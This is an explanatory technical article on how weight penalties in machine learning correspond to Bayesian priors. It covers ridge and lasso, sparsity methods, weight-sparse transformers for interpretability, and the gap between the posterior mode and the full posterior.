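# Regularisation penalties as priors: what they can and cannot impose on a trained model's preferences

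## How a penalty on weights can be read as a prior belief

A regularisation penalty is an extra term in the quantity that a machine-learning model is trained to minimise. It raises that quantity more for some settings of the model than for others, even when they fit the data equally well. The most common penalty is the sum of the squares of the model's adjustable numbers, multiplied by a constant. Bayesian statistics, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, describes adding a penalty as stating, before looking at the data, which settings are plausible. For simple models, the two descriptions lead to exactly the same fitted model. For large neural networks, the match depends on assumptions that can fail, and claims about what a penalty makes a model "prefer" depend on the same assumptions.

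### Loss, likelihood and prior

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. A straight-line fit has two, and a large neural network has billions. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model's predictions match the examples. Squared error, a standard loss, is the sum of the squared differences between the predictions and the correct values.

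Many loss functions are derived from a probability. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20 tosses. If the coin's chance of heads is p, the probability of that outcome is 1140 × p¹⁷ × (1 − p)³. Treated as a function of p with the outcome fixed, the same expression is the likelihood of p. It peaks at about 0.24 when p = 0.85, compared with about 0.001 for a fair coin, so maximum likelihood estimation gives an estimate of 0.85. Hanada notes that choosing the peak is a convention that no theorem requires.

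Somebody who has handled a lot of coins will doubt an estimate of 0.85. A prior expresses that doubt as a probability distribution over p, stated before the tosses. Suppose the prior is proportional to p¹⁰ × (1 − p)¹⁰, which peaks at one half. Under Bayes' rule, we multiply the likelihood by the prior and rescale the product so that its total is 1. The result, called the posterior, is proportional to p²⁷ × (1 − p)¹³ and peaks at 27/40, or 0.675, which is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. The prior has the same effect as ten earlier heads and ten earlier tails. Ting (2026), in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*, also interprets priors of this family as records of earlier observations.

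### From the posterior to the penalty

Write w for all the weights and D for the data. Bayes' rule is then

p(w | D) = p(D | w) × p(w) / p(D)

where p(D | w) is the likelihood, p(w) the prior and p(w | D) the posterior. The denominator does not depend on w, so it has no influence on where the peak lies. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing which w comes out on top, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum:

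−ln p(w | D) = −ln p(D | w) − ln p(w) + constant

The first term on the right of this equation corresponds to the loss and the second to the penalty, so the w that minimises their sum is the MAP estimate.

To get a familiar formula out of it, suppose that each correct value tᵢ equals the model's prediction f(xᵢ, w) plus independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with variance σ². The density of one observation is proportional to exp(−(tᵢ − f(xᵢ, w))² / 2σ²). Multiplying over the observations and taking the negative logarithm gives squared error:

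−ln p(D | w) = (1/2σ²) Σᵢ (tᵢ − f(xᵢ, w))² + constant

Suppose too that each weight has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance η². The same step gives

−ln p(w) = (1/2η²) Σⱼ wⱼ² + constant

Add the two lines and multiply by 2σ², which rescales the sum without moving its minimum. What remains to minimise is

E(w) = Σᵢ (tᵢ − f(xᵢ, w))² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ², with λ = σ²/η²

The second term is the L2 penalty. When f is linear in the weights, minimising E(w) is ridge regression, and Ting gives this derivation for that case. The strength λ is the noise variance divided by the prior variance, so noisier data or a narrower prior raises it. For instance, a noise standard deviation of 2 and a prior standard deviation of 0.5 give λ = 2²/0.5² = 16.

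A penalty can also be converted into a prior. A penalty R(w) added to squared error corresponds to a prior proportional to exp(−R(w)/2σ²), provided that this expression has a finite total and so can serve as a probability distribution. Polson and Sokolov (2019), in *Bayesian Regularization*, list several such pairs. A penalty on absolute values, which can make weights exactly zero, matches a Laplace prior. A Cauchy prior matches a penalty that grows only logarithmically, so increasing an already large weight adds little to the penalty. A flat prior contributes no penalty, and *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) recovers ordinary least squares from it.

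Penalties of this kind were first used to stabilise estimates. Polson and Sokolov trace them to Tikhonov's 1943 work on problems in which a slight change in the data drastically alters the solution. In *Ridge Regression*, Hoerl and Kennard (1970) addressed the same problem in statistics, where least squares performs poorly when the input variables are correlated. They added small positive quantities to the diagonal of the matrix that least squares inverts, accepting some bias in exchange for a smaller average squared error.

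Neural-network researchers arrived at the L2 penalty through weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. The two are equivalent under plain gradient descent, where each step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, because the slope of the penalty at a weight is proportional to the weight itself. In *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization* (1991), Krogh and Hertz explained why weight decay helps, crediting Hinton with an earlier use in 1987. They analysed a linear network learning from noisy targets and found that average error on new inputs is lowest when the decay strength equals the noise variance divided by the mean squared size of the true weights. This is the ridge ratio again, but they derived it by minimising error, without assuming a prior belief. Weight decay also reduced error on unseen words in their test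 of a network of about 8,400 weights that learned to pronounce English words.

The Bayesian reading of network penalties dates from the same few years. Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman (1990) remarked in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting* that one can interpret their complexity penalty as an assumption about the prior distribution of the weights. MacKay built a full framework on this idea in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, treating the data error as a log likelihood and the weight-decay term as a log prior.

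### Prior strength against the amount of data

The simplest possible model has one weight and predicts that single number every time. Take noise of variance 1, a prior of variance 1 centred on zero, and n observations that average 3. Then λ = 1, and the quantity to minimise is Σᵢ (tᵢ − w)² + w². Setting its slope to zero gives (n + 1)w = 3n, so the estimate is

w = 3n/(n + 1)

One observation of 3 gives an estimate of 1.5, halfway between the prior's centre and the data. A hundred observations averaging 3 give about 2.97. The estimate is the average of the n real observations and one imaginary observation equal to zero. For a general λ, the formula's denominator becomes n + λ, as if there were λ imaginary zeros. The number of imaginary observations stays fixed as real ones accumulate, so enough data will override even a prior that assigns the true value a very low density. Under this prior,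 a weight of 10 has a density e⁵⁰ times lower than a weight of zero, but a hundred observations averaging 10 still bring the estimate to about 9.9.

If a prior gives a value zero probability, however, no amount of data can raise it, because the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. In the coin example, if the prior excludes every p above one half, the MAP estimate is exactly 0.5 after 17 heads in 20 tosses, and still 0.5 after 17,000 heads in 20,000 tosses. The matching penalty is infinite, since −ln 0 is infinite, which makes it a hard constraint. Removing a connection from a network imposes such a constraint, because no amount of data can then give that connection a weight. A Gaussian prior does not impose one, because its density is low far from zero but positive everywhere.

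The imaginary zeros keep their number only if the loss is a sum over the examples. In practice engineers usually average the loss, so that its size does not depend on how many examples there are, and give the penalty a fixed coefficient c. Multiplying the averaged objective by n shows what this does: λ equals nc, and the implied prior variance is σ²/(nc). The prior tightens as the data set grows. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* writes this out openly, with the number of samples inside the formula for the Gaussian prior. In the one-weight example the effect is drastic:

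| Observations | Estimate, summed loss, λ = 1 | Estimate, averaged loss, c = 1 | Prior variance implied by the averaged loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.73 | 1.50 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 2.97 | 1.50 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 0.001 |

With the averaged loss, each real observation adds another imaginary observation of zero, so the estimate stays the same as the data set grows. A belief held before seeing the data cannot depend on how much data will arrive, so keeping the same prior as n grows requires lowering c in proportion to 1/n. The coefficient alone therefore doesn't determine the prior. With unit noise, c = 0.0001 implies a prior variance of 1 for 10,000 examples and 0.01 for a million.

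Data also override a prior only where they constrain the weights. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the two inputs are equal in every example, and the correct answer is always four times their common value. Then (4, 0), (2, 2), (10, −6) and any other pair that adds up to 4 fit perfectly, and more examples of the same kind will never distinguish between them. The sums of squares for these three pairs are 16, 8 and 136, so an L2 penalty, however weak, puts the solution at or very near (2, 2). Krogh and Hertz proved for linear networks that weight decay shrinks the part of the weight vector that the examples leave undetermined to zero during training, and that an infinitesimal decay is enough to select the smallest weight vector that fits the examples.

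### Three senses of "preference"

Favouring (2, 2) over (4, 0) is a preference in the sense that training arrives at one solution rather than others that also fit the data. Machine-learning researchers also call this an inductive bias, and the derivation above covers only this kind of preference.

People also say that a reward model, which is trained on human comparisons to score answers, has preferences. If it gives a polite refusal 2.1 and a curt one 0.7, it "prefers" the polite one. Here the preference is an ordering of answers, and it is part of what the model computes. Two reward models could fit the same comparisons and still rank a new pair of answers in opposite ways. Inductive bias then determines which ranking training produces.

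The word "preference" can also describe what a trained model tends to do. A chatbot that usually agrees with its users' mistakes has a preference for agreement. A small weight vector does not by itself imply either agreement or candour. To infer a model's tendencies from a penalty on its weights, one has to know which functions the small weight vectors compute and how those functions act on inputs outside the training data. Training on human feedback often adds a different penalty, which keeps the model's outputs near those of a reference model. This penalty can also be read as a prior.

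### What the reading assumes

Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, describe Bayesian inference as combining a prior, a likelihood and Bayes' rule. They argue that because the rule follows from the axioms of probability, poor results must come from the prior or the likelihood. Nobody disputes the algebra that lets a penalty be read as a prior, but the reading depends on the prior, the likelihood and the further assumption that training reaches the peak of the posterior.

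**The loss is a negative log likelihood.** Squared error qualifies if the noise is Gaussian with constant variance. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is by definition the negative log of the probability the model gave to the correct labels. The premise also requires the examples to be independent evidence, because their losses are added up. If every document appears twice in a training set, the summed loss doubles and the prior counts for half as much, even though the copies add no information.

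The penalty is a negative log prior. This reading has few formal requirements, but a prior should also express what someone believed beforehand, and penalties seldom start out that way. For example, Ting notes that λ can be chosen by cross-validation, which tries several values and keeps the one that performs best on data held out of the fit. An early result from MacKay suggests that a convenient prior can be a poor one. He scored each trained network by its evidence, the probability that the model as a whole gives to the data, and these scores tracked the error on new data very well. They tracked it much less closely when he forced all the weights to decay at the same rate, which amounts to a single Gaussian prior for every weight in the network.

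This premise holds even less well in current practice. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) points out that developers usually train large networks with decoupled weight decay, which breaks the classical Bayesian interpretation. Modern optimisers rescale the slope of the loss separately for each weight. Decoupled decay shrinks the weights without this rescaling, so the shrinkage is no longer the slope of a fixed penalty inside the loss.

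Reading the trained weights as a MAP estimate assumes that **training finds the minimum** of the penalised loss. It does in ridge regression, which has only one minimum and a formula for it, but this isn't guaranteed for a network with non-linear units. Krogh and Hertz pictured such a network's perfectly fitting solutions as curved valleys, possibly disconnected from one another. They argued that a small weight decay leads to the smallest weight vector in whichever valley training has entered, but a smaller one may lie in a valley that training never reaches. *Lecture notes* (2026), a text on Gaussian processes and feature learning, treats noisy gradient descent with weight decay as a way of drawing samples from the posterior. The decay still sets the width of the prior, as in the derivation, but the posterior describes an ensemble of trained networks. A single training run yields one draw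 from that ensemble, which need not be near the MAP estimate.

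## How a Laplace prior makes a model sparse

Under a Gaussian prior, the one-weight estimate 3n/(n + λ) is smaller than the average of the data but never reaches zero, however large λ is. A Laplace prior can make the MAP estimate of a weight exactly zero when the data support that weight only weakly. A model with many weights can therefore be sparse, meaning that most of its weights are exactly zero.

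### From the Laplace density to the L1 penalty

The Laplace density centred on zero is

p(w) = (1/2b) exp(−|w|/b)

It consists of two exponential curves that meet in a sharp point at zero, and b sets how slowly they fall away. If every weight has an independent Laplace prior with the same b, the negative logarithm is

−ln p(w) = (1/b) Σⱼ |wⱼ| + constant

The rest of the negative log posterior is the squared error divided by 2σ², as in the Gaussian case. Multiplying the whole sum by σ² leaves

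½ Σᵢ (tᵢ − f(xᵢ, w))² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|, with λ = σ²/b

The second term is the L1 penalty. Polson and Sokolov write its coefficient as 2σ²/b because they do not halve the squared error. Halving the squared error makes the L2 penalty (λ/2) Σⱼ wⱼ², with λ still equal to σ²/η².

When f is linear in the weights, minimising this expression is the lasso, a name that Tibshirani introduced in 1996. According to Polson and Sokolov, Williams had put Laplace priors on the weights of neural networks a year earlier. Statisticians use the lasso to find the few inputs that matter among many. The most direct method would be to add a fixed penalty for every nonzero weight, but this leads to a hard combinatorial search over subsets of inputs. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (Bach, Jenatton and colleagues, 2011) describes the L1 penalty as the traditional convex approximation to that fixed penalty.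 For a linear model with squared error, adding the L1 penalty keeps the objective convex, so every local minimum is also a global one.

### Soft thresholding

Take one weight, noise of variance 1 and a single observation z, which is also the unpenalised estimate. The quantity to minimise is

½(z − w)² + λ|w|

For positive w, the slope of this expression is w − z + λ. Setting it to zero gives w = z − λ, which is positive only if z is larger than λ. For negative w, the same calculation gives w = z + λ, which is negative only if z is below −λ. If z lies between −λ and λ, neither solution is valid. The expression then rises in both directions from zero, so the minimum is at w = 0. In one formula,

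w = sign(z) × max(|z| − λ, 0)

This operation is soft thresholding: the estimate moves toward zero by λ and stops if it gets there. The Gaussian prior gives w = z/(1 + λ) on the same data. With λ = 1, the L1 penalty subtracts up to 1 and the L2 penalty halves everything:

| Unpenalised estimate | L1 estimate | L2 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
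| −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |

The difference comes from the slope of each penalty at zero. The L2 penalty has slope λw, which vanishes as w approaches zero. Moving a weight slightly away from zero therefore barely raises the penalty, so even a slight improvement in fit moves the minimum away from zero. The L1 penalty has slope λ at every positive w and −λ at every negative w, however close to zero. A weight therefore stays at zero unless moving it lowers the squared error by more than λ per unit of distance. At w = 0, the squared error falls at a rate of 3 when z = 3 and 0.5 when z = 0.5, so with λ = 1 the weight moves away from zero only in the first case.

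The Laplace density also falls more slowly than the Gaussian far from zero. With b = 1, the Laplace density at a weight of 10 is e¹⁰ times lower than at zero, compared with e⁵⁰ under the earlier Gaussian prior. Choosing a Laplace prior therefore means expecting many weights near zero and a few large ones.

More data can still override such a zero, because the threshold for the mean of n observations falls to λ/n. With λ = 1, one observation of 0.5 gives an estimate of 0, but a hundred observations averaging 0.5 give 0.49. The zeros also occur only at the posterior's peak, since a continuous prior gives no probability to the exact value zero.

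### What the penalty leaves unsettled

Soft thresholding also subtracts λ from large weights, even when they are plainly not noise. Raising λ to remove more noise makes this bias worse. Suppose most true weights are zero and their unpenalised estimates scatter around zero with standard deviation 1. Setting λ = 1 zeroes about 68% of those estimates. Setting λ = 3 zeroes 99.7%, but it also shrinks the estimate of a true weight of 10 to around 7. Other priors ease this trade-off. The horseshoe prior, which Polson and Sokolov review, has an infinite spike at zero and tails heavy enough to leave large weights almost unshrunk.

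Correlated inputs cause a different problem. In the earlier example with two identical inputs, any weights that added up to 4 fitted the data, and the L2 penalty was smallest at (2, 2). The L1 penalty is the same for (2, 2), (4, 0), (1, 3) and every other non-negative pair with that sum, so it does not determine the weights. If the inputs differ slightly, it does, but a small change in the data can move all the weight from one input to the other. Suppose the second input is always 1% larger than the first. Among the weights that fit the data, the L1 penalty is then smallest with 3.96 on the second input and 0 on the first. If the second input is instead 1% smaller, the penalty is smallest with 4 on the first and 0 on the second. A weak L2 penalty gives about (1.98, 2.00) in the first case and (2.02, 2.00) in the second. A zero from the lasso is therefore poor evidence that an input is irrelevant,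 because the weight may have gone to a near-copy of that input.

The L1 penalty also makes weights sparse only in the coordinates to which it applies. The weight vector (3, 0) has an L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) of 3. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns it into roughly (2.12, 2.12), with an L1 norm of 4.24. The sum of squares is 9 in both cases, so rotation does not change an L2 penalty. A Laplace prior therefore assumes that the model is simple in one particular set of coordinates. In a neural network, those coordinates are normally the connections between individual neurons. If the network represents a concept as a pattern across hundreds of neurons, a simple rule about that concept may need many nonzero weights.

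### Removing whole units

Scattered zeros may leave every neuron in a network connected to something. To remove entire neurons, one can put all the outgoing weights of each neuron in a group and penalise the length of each group:

λ Σ_g ‖w_g‖, where ‖w_g‖ is the square root of the sum of squares within group g

Bach and colleagues explain that this penalty acts like an L1 penalty on the list of group lengths, so it tends to set whole groups to zero but does not promote zeros within a group. For a single group with unpenalised estimates z, the solution is z multiplied by max(1 − λ/‖z‖, 0). With λ = 1, the group (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (2.4, 3.2), while (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and becomes (0, 0). The group (0.1, 5) becomes about (0.08, 4). Its small weight stays nonzero because the other weight is large, whereas an ordinary L1 penalty of the same strength would set the small weight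 to zero.

A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero has no effect on the output and can be deleted. A prior can treat each neuron's outgoing weights as a group w_g, with a density proportional to exp(−‖w_g‖/b) for each group. Choosing this prior means expecting each neuron to be either useful as a whole or not needed. Bach and colleagues also describe overlapping groups that force the nonzero weights to form one unbroken stretch, which suits diagnosing tumours from measurements taken along the genome.

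### Getting exact zeros in a network

Soft thresholding solves the one-weight problem in a single calculation, but engineers train networks by gradient steps, which seldom land on exact zeros under an L1 penalty. For z = 0.5 and λ = 1, the correct weight is zero, but gradient steps starting from 0.02 with a step size of 0.1 give −0.032, 0.121, 0.059, 0.003 and −0.047. The weight keeps overshooting because the penalty's slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero instead of shrinking gradually. Smaller steps reduce the overshoot, but the weight would still land exactly on zero only by coincidence.

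Ziyin and Wang (2022), in *spred*, applied ordinary gradient descent and Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, directly to the L1 objective of a lasso problem with a known exact solution. Neither method reached a sparse solution at any learning rate they tried, from 0.001 to 1.

A proximal step solves the problem by taking a gradient step on the loss alone, then applying the penalty through soft thresholding, with a threshold of λ times the step size. In the example above, the loss step moves the weight from 0.02 to 0.068, and a threshold of 0.1 sets it to exactly zero. The next loss step moves it to 0.05, which is also below the threshold, so it returns to zero. For z = 3, the same procedure settles at the correct answer of 2. Proximal steps are a standard way to solve the lasso, but Ziyin and Wang consider it unclear how to extend these iterative thresholding algorithms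 to general non-convex problems such as network training.

Engineers can instead train with approximate L1 gradients and then delete every weight below some cut-off. The cut-off then produces the zeros, and the Laplace prior doesn't specify where to set it. A weight's size can also be a misleading guide to its importance. Researchers publishing in the online Transformer Circuits Thread studied virtual weights, which are effective connections between parts of a network that may lie several layers apart. In a trained transformer, they found helpful and harmful virtual weights across the whole range of sizes. They could remove the least effective 70% while increasing the loss by only 0.01 nats, but they had to select those weights by effect rather than by magnitude.

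Ziyin and Wang's method, spred, replaces each weight with a product of two trainable numbers and applies ordinary weight decay to both. This works because an L2 penalty on two factors can act as an L1 penalty on their product. The new objective is smooth wherever the original loss is, so standard optimisers can minimise it. Ziyin and Wang prove that its local minima correspond to those of the L1 objective, even when the loss is not convex. The rewriting adds no bad local minima, though it does not remove those that the L1 objective already had. In the group version, one extra number multiplies all the weights in a group.

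Ziyin and Wang first tested spred on the lasso problem, where it matched the exact solution at every penalty strength they tried. They then tested it on gene data sets, with about 300 samples and 40,000 inputs each. On one breast cancer data set, a network trained with a direct L1 penalty classified 17.9% of the test samples correctly, while models trained with spred reached 46.8%. Ziyin and Wang think the direct penalty failed because gradient descent did not find a sparse solution. They also used spred to compress ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. With only one weight in 500 left, the network was still more than 90% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, compared with 93% for the full network. Spred can bring weights to zero without a cut-off, but Ziyin and Wang suggest using one of about 0.001 for networks to shorten training.

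### Weight-sparse transformers

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a much stricter form of sparsity. The researchers, at OpenAI, wanted language models whose internal workings people could follow. In a dense network, almost every weight is nonzero and each neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. One hypothesis, superposition, is that a dense network approximates a much larger sparse one by packing many concepts into the same neurons. The researchers reasoned that a neuron with only a few connections would be less able to represent many concepts at once.

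The researchers trained GPT-2-style transformers, most with eight layers, on Python code. After every step of AdamW, a version of Adam with decoupled weight decay, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, leaving every matrix with the same fraction of nonzero entries. A zeroed weight could return if an update made it large enough. The matrices started dense, and the researchers usually tightened the limit over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers also limited neuron activity, allowing about one activation in four to be nonzero, and added one dense table of which token tends to follow which, so that the sparse weights did not have to store those frequencies.

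This design constrains the number of nonzero weights and uses no Laplace prior. The selection step keeps the largest weights without shrinking them and sets the rest to zero, so with a cut-off between 0.5 and 3, the estimates 3 and 0.5 become 3 and 0. The models also had weight decay, with a coefficient of 0.1, but the zeros came from the selection step.

A closer Bayesian counterpart is the spike-and-slab prior, under which each weight is exactly zero with probability 1 − θ and otherwise comes from a Gaussian. In Polson and Sokolov's derivation, the negative log posterior then includes a penalty of ln((1 − θ)/θ) for every nonzero weight, whatever its size. With θ = 0.001, the penalty is about 6.9. Gao and colleagues instead imposed a fixed limit on the number of nonzero weights. Read as a prior, the final limit rules out any model that exceeds it. They also tested a smooth approximation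 to a penalty on the number of nonzero weights, which gave slightly higher loss than their selection method at every level of sparsity.

To measure whether the models had become easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task when everything outside it was frozen at its average activity. They then counted the circuit's connections. At comparable pretraining loss (the prediction error on general training text), circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in the dense one. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 nodes and 9 connections. Deleting a circuit alone severely damaged performance on its task.

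For a fixed total number of weights, more zeros meant smaller circuits but worse prediction. Making the network larger with the same number of nonzero weights gave both smaller circuits and better prediction. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar capability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply full blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. They had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce frontier models. OpenAI (2025), in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, adds that large parts of these small models' computation remain uninterpreted.

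Smaller circuits are only indirect evidence of a simpler model, because the search for a circuit can distort what it finds. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained his own sparse models and mostly reproduced the reduction in circuit size. He then searched for a circuit that would perform a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found one with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes.

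In another test, the model had to predict "him" or "her" from two names. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences that paired a man with a woman. The full model was also right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, but many of the circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability in those cases. They apparently relied on a shortcut, such as choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name's gender. Drori attributes this to the search method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. His results still make the 16-fold figure a less reliable measure of how much simpler the whole model is.

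Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined one nonzero weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They removed the weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then tested the rule on new text. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. In the model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of the nonzero weights reliably passed. In two models that Drori had trained with the same architecture, 9.6% passed in the sparse one and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparsity made individual weights easier to explain, but in each model more than four-fifths of the nonzero weights had no short rule that reliably passed.

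### How a model computes and what it does

Zeros in the weights can change how a model reaches its answers without changing the answers. Suppose two neurons inside a network have the same activity on every input. Output weights of (2, 2) and (4, 0) on these neurons compute the same function. The second version is simpler to read, but no user could tell them apart from the model's answers. Sparsity can change the answers if the two quantities are instead inputs that happened to be equal in the training data. Both sets of weights then fit the training data equally well, but on a new example with inputs 1 and 3, the weights (2, 2) give 8 and the weights (4, 0) give 4.

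Most of the evidence suggests that weight sparsity changes how the transformers compute. Gao and colleagues compared the loss of sparse and dense models token by token and found that largely the same tokens were hard for both. The correlation was about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random starting points. This comparison covers only text like the training data, but they also tested a sparse model on very long lists. Its circuit for counting nested brackets averaged over all the preceding text, which suggested that a very long list would dilute the count and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this error, and so did dense models of similar capability.

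## Why the penalised solution is not the full Bayesian answer

Training with an L1 penalty gives the weights that somebody with a Laplace prior would find most probable. This MAP estimate is only the peak of the posterior, and an answer based on the whole posterior can differ from it. Choosing the penalty also doesn't show that whoever chose it held that prior belief.

### One weight, two answers

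Take one weight with unit noise, an unpenalised estimate of 0.5 and a Laplace prior with λ = 1. Soft thresholding gives a MAP estimate of 0. The posterior density is proportional to

exp(−½(w − 0.5)² − |w|)

Completing the square on each side of zero turns this into pieces of two Gaussian curves, each with variance 1:

| Side of zero | Density proportional to | Area relative to a full curve | Share of probability | Average on that side |
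|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above | exp(−½(w + 0.5)²) | 0.309 | 63% | 0.641 |
| Below | e × exp(−½(w − 1.5)²) | 0.182 | 37% | −0.439 |

The posterior mean is therefore 0.63 × 0.641 − 0.37 × 0.439, or about 0.24. If the prior is right, this estimate has an expected squared error of 0.50, the lowest possible, compared with 0.55 for an estimate of 0. The gap between the mode and the mean shrinks as the evidence grows. For an unpenalised estimate of 1.2, the mode is 0.2 and the mean is 0.62, but for an unpenalised estimate of 3, they are 2 and 2.03. With a Gaussian prior the mode and the mean coincide, so ridge regression does not have this problem.

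Only the mode contains exact zeros. Draws from a Laplace prior almost never do, so Bach and colleagues conclude that it is not really a sparse prior. The draws are not even approximately sparse. In a long list of them, the largest tenth by magnitude account for about 60% of the sum of squares, compared with 44% for Gaussian draws and 100% for a list in which nine out of ten entries are zero.

The lasso can estimate coefficients poorly even when they follow a Laplace distribution. *On Bayesian Estimation and Proximity Operators* (Gribonval and Nikolova, 2018) describes such a case, with far fewer measurements than unknowns and very little noise. Ridge regression recovers the coefficients more accurately there than the lasso does, even though the lasso's L1 penalty is the one that corresponds to a Laplace prior.

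### A good estimate from a poor posterior

With many weights, the posterior's peak can be far from nearly all of its probability. Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart (2015), in *Bayesian Linear Regression with Sparse Priors*, proved this for n coefficients that are all truly zero, each observed once with noise of variance 1. At the usual lasso strength for this setting, about √(2 ln n), the posterior probability within a Euclidean distance of order √(n/ln n) of the truth tends to zero as n grows. But the error of the lasso estimate, which is the posterior's peak, stays near the minimax level, the smallest worst-case error that any method can guarantee. That level is of order √(s ln n) when s coefficients are nonzero.

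For a million coefficients, λ is about 5.26. If all of them are truly zero, the lasso sets them all to zero in about 86% of data sets, because the noise seldom exceeds 5.26 in any of them. But a single observation with unit noise barely changes a prior this narrow, so each coefficient in a posterior draw still has a typical size of about 0.27. A million errors of that size put the draw about 270 from the truth. The order in the theorem, √n/λ, is about 190, ignoring constants.

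With ten nonzero coefficients, the minimax order is √(10 × 13.8), or about 12. If those ten are large, the lasso subtracts 5.26 from each, which puts its estimate about 17 from the true coefficient vector. The theorem assumes that every coefficient is zero, but coefficients in this setting do not affect one another, so the other 999,990 would still spread the posterior just as widely.

Changing λ doesn't help. Reducing the posterior's spread to 12 would take a λ of about 120, which would wipe out a true coefficient of 50. With λ = 1, the order in the theorem rises to √n, or 1,000. Castillo and colleagues attribute the failure to the trade-off already seen in the lasso's bias, since a single λ has to both remove the noise and describe the nonzero coefficients. They credit the lasso's success to the geometry of the mode and call the full posterior "a useless object". Its spread can't be used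 as error bars for the lasso.

### Separating "is it zero" from "how large is it"

The spike-and-slab prior avoids this trade-off by using separate numbers: θ for the probability that a coefficient is nonzero, and a width for the slab, the distribution of the nonzero ones. Suppose θ is 1 in 100,000, so that about ten coefficients in a million are nonzero, and the slab is a Gaussian with variance 99. For an observation z, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the coefficient is nonzero as

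θ/(1 − θ) × (1/10) × exp(0.495z²)

If it is nonzero, its posterior mean is 0.99z, so the slab shrinks it by only 1%. The table compares this with the lasso at λ = 5.26:

| Observation | Lasso estimate | Probability of being nonzero, spike-and-slab | Posterior mean, spike-and-slab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.01% | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 19% | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 98% | 5.83 |
| 8 | 2.74 | over 99.99% | 7.92 |

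The posterior also expresses doubt about an observation of 5, where the lasso gives only a zero.

Castillo and colleagues proved that priors of this type can recover sparse coefficients at close to the best possible rate if they give rapidly decreasing probability to larger numbers of nonzero coefficients and the inputs are not too strongly correlated. If the nonzero coefficients are also large enough to detect, the posterior concentrates on the correct set of them. They used a Laplace slab, whose λ could stay constant or even tend to zero because the slab no longer had to produce the zeros.

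A full Bayesian answer that weighs every possible set of nonzero coefficients is hard to compute. A million coefficients have 2^1,000,000 such sets, and the algorithms that Castillo and colleagues surveyed in 2015 handled up to hundreds or thousands of coefficients. The lasso can be fitted with many more because its objective is convex.

The horseshoe prior avoids the search over sets because it is continuous. Each coefficient has a Gaussian prior whose standard deviation is the product of a shared scale and an individual one. A small shared scale pulls all the coefficients towards zero, but the individual scales have a heavy-tailed distribution, so a coefficient can stay far from zero if the evidence for it is strong.

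*Nearly Optimal Bayesian Shrinkage for High Dimensional Regression* (Song and Liang, 2017) gives conditions under which continuous priors match the accuracy of spike-and-slab priors. The prior must put nearly all its probability in a tiny interval around zero, and its tails must be heavy and flat enough to leave large coefficients plausible. The Laplace prior has a single scale that controls both its peak and its tails, and Song and Liang found that its posterior does not converge to the true coefficients when error is measured by the sum of absolute differences. Continuous priors still give no exact zeros, so they use a cut-off, based on the width of the prior's peak, to decide which coefficients count as nonzero.

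### From a penalty back to a belief

Gribonval proved in 2011 that, when one observes an unknown signal directly with Gaussian noise, the posterior mean under any prior also minimises squared error plus some penalty. That penalty usually differs from the negative log prior unless the prior is Gaussian, so one cannot safely infer a prior belief from a penalty alone.

The one-weight example shows how to find the penalty whose minimiser is the posterior mean. The posterior mean is 0.24 when the unpenalised estimate is 0.5. For 0.24 to minimise ½(0.5 − w)² plus a penalty, the penalty's slope at 0.24 must be 0.5 − 0.24 = 0.26. Repeating this for every possible observation gives the whole penalty. It resembles an L1 penalty far from zero but has a rounded bottom, like an L2 penalty, so it produces no exact zeros. An engineer who uses this penalty might hold the matching rounded prior and take the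 posterior mode, or hold a Laplace prior and take the posterior mean, and the fitted weight would be the same.

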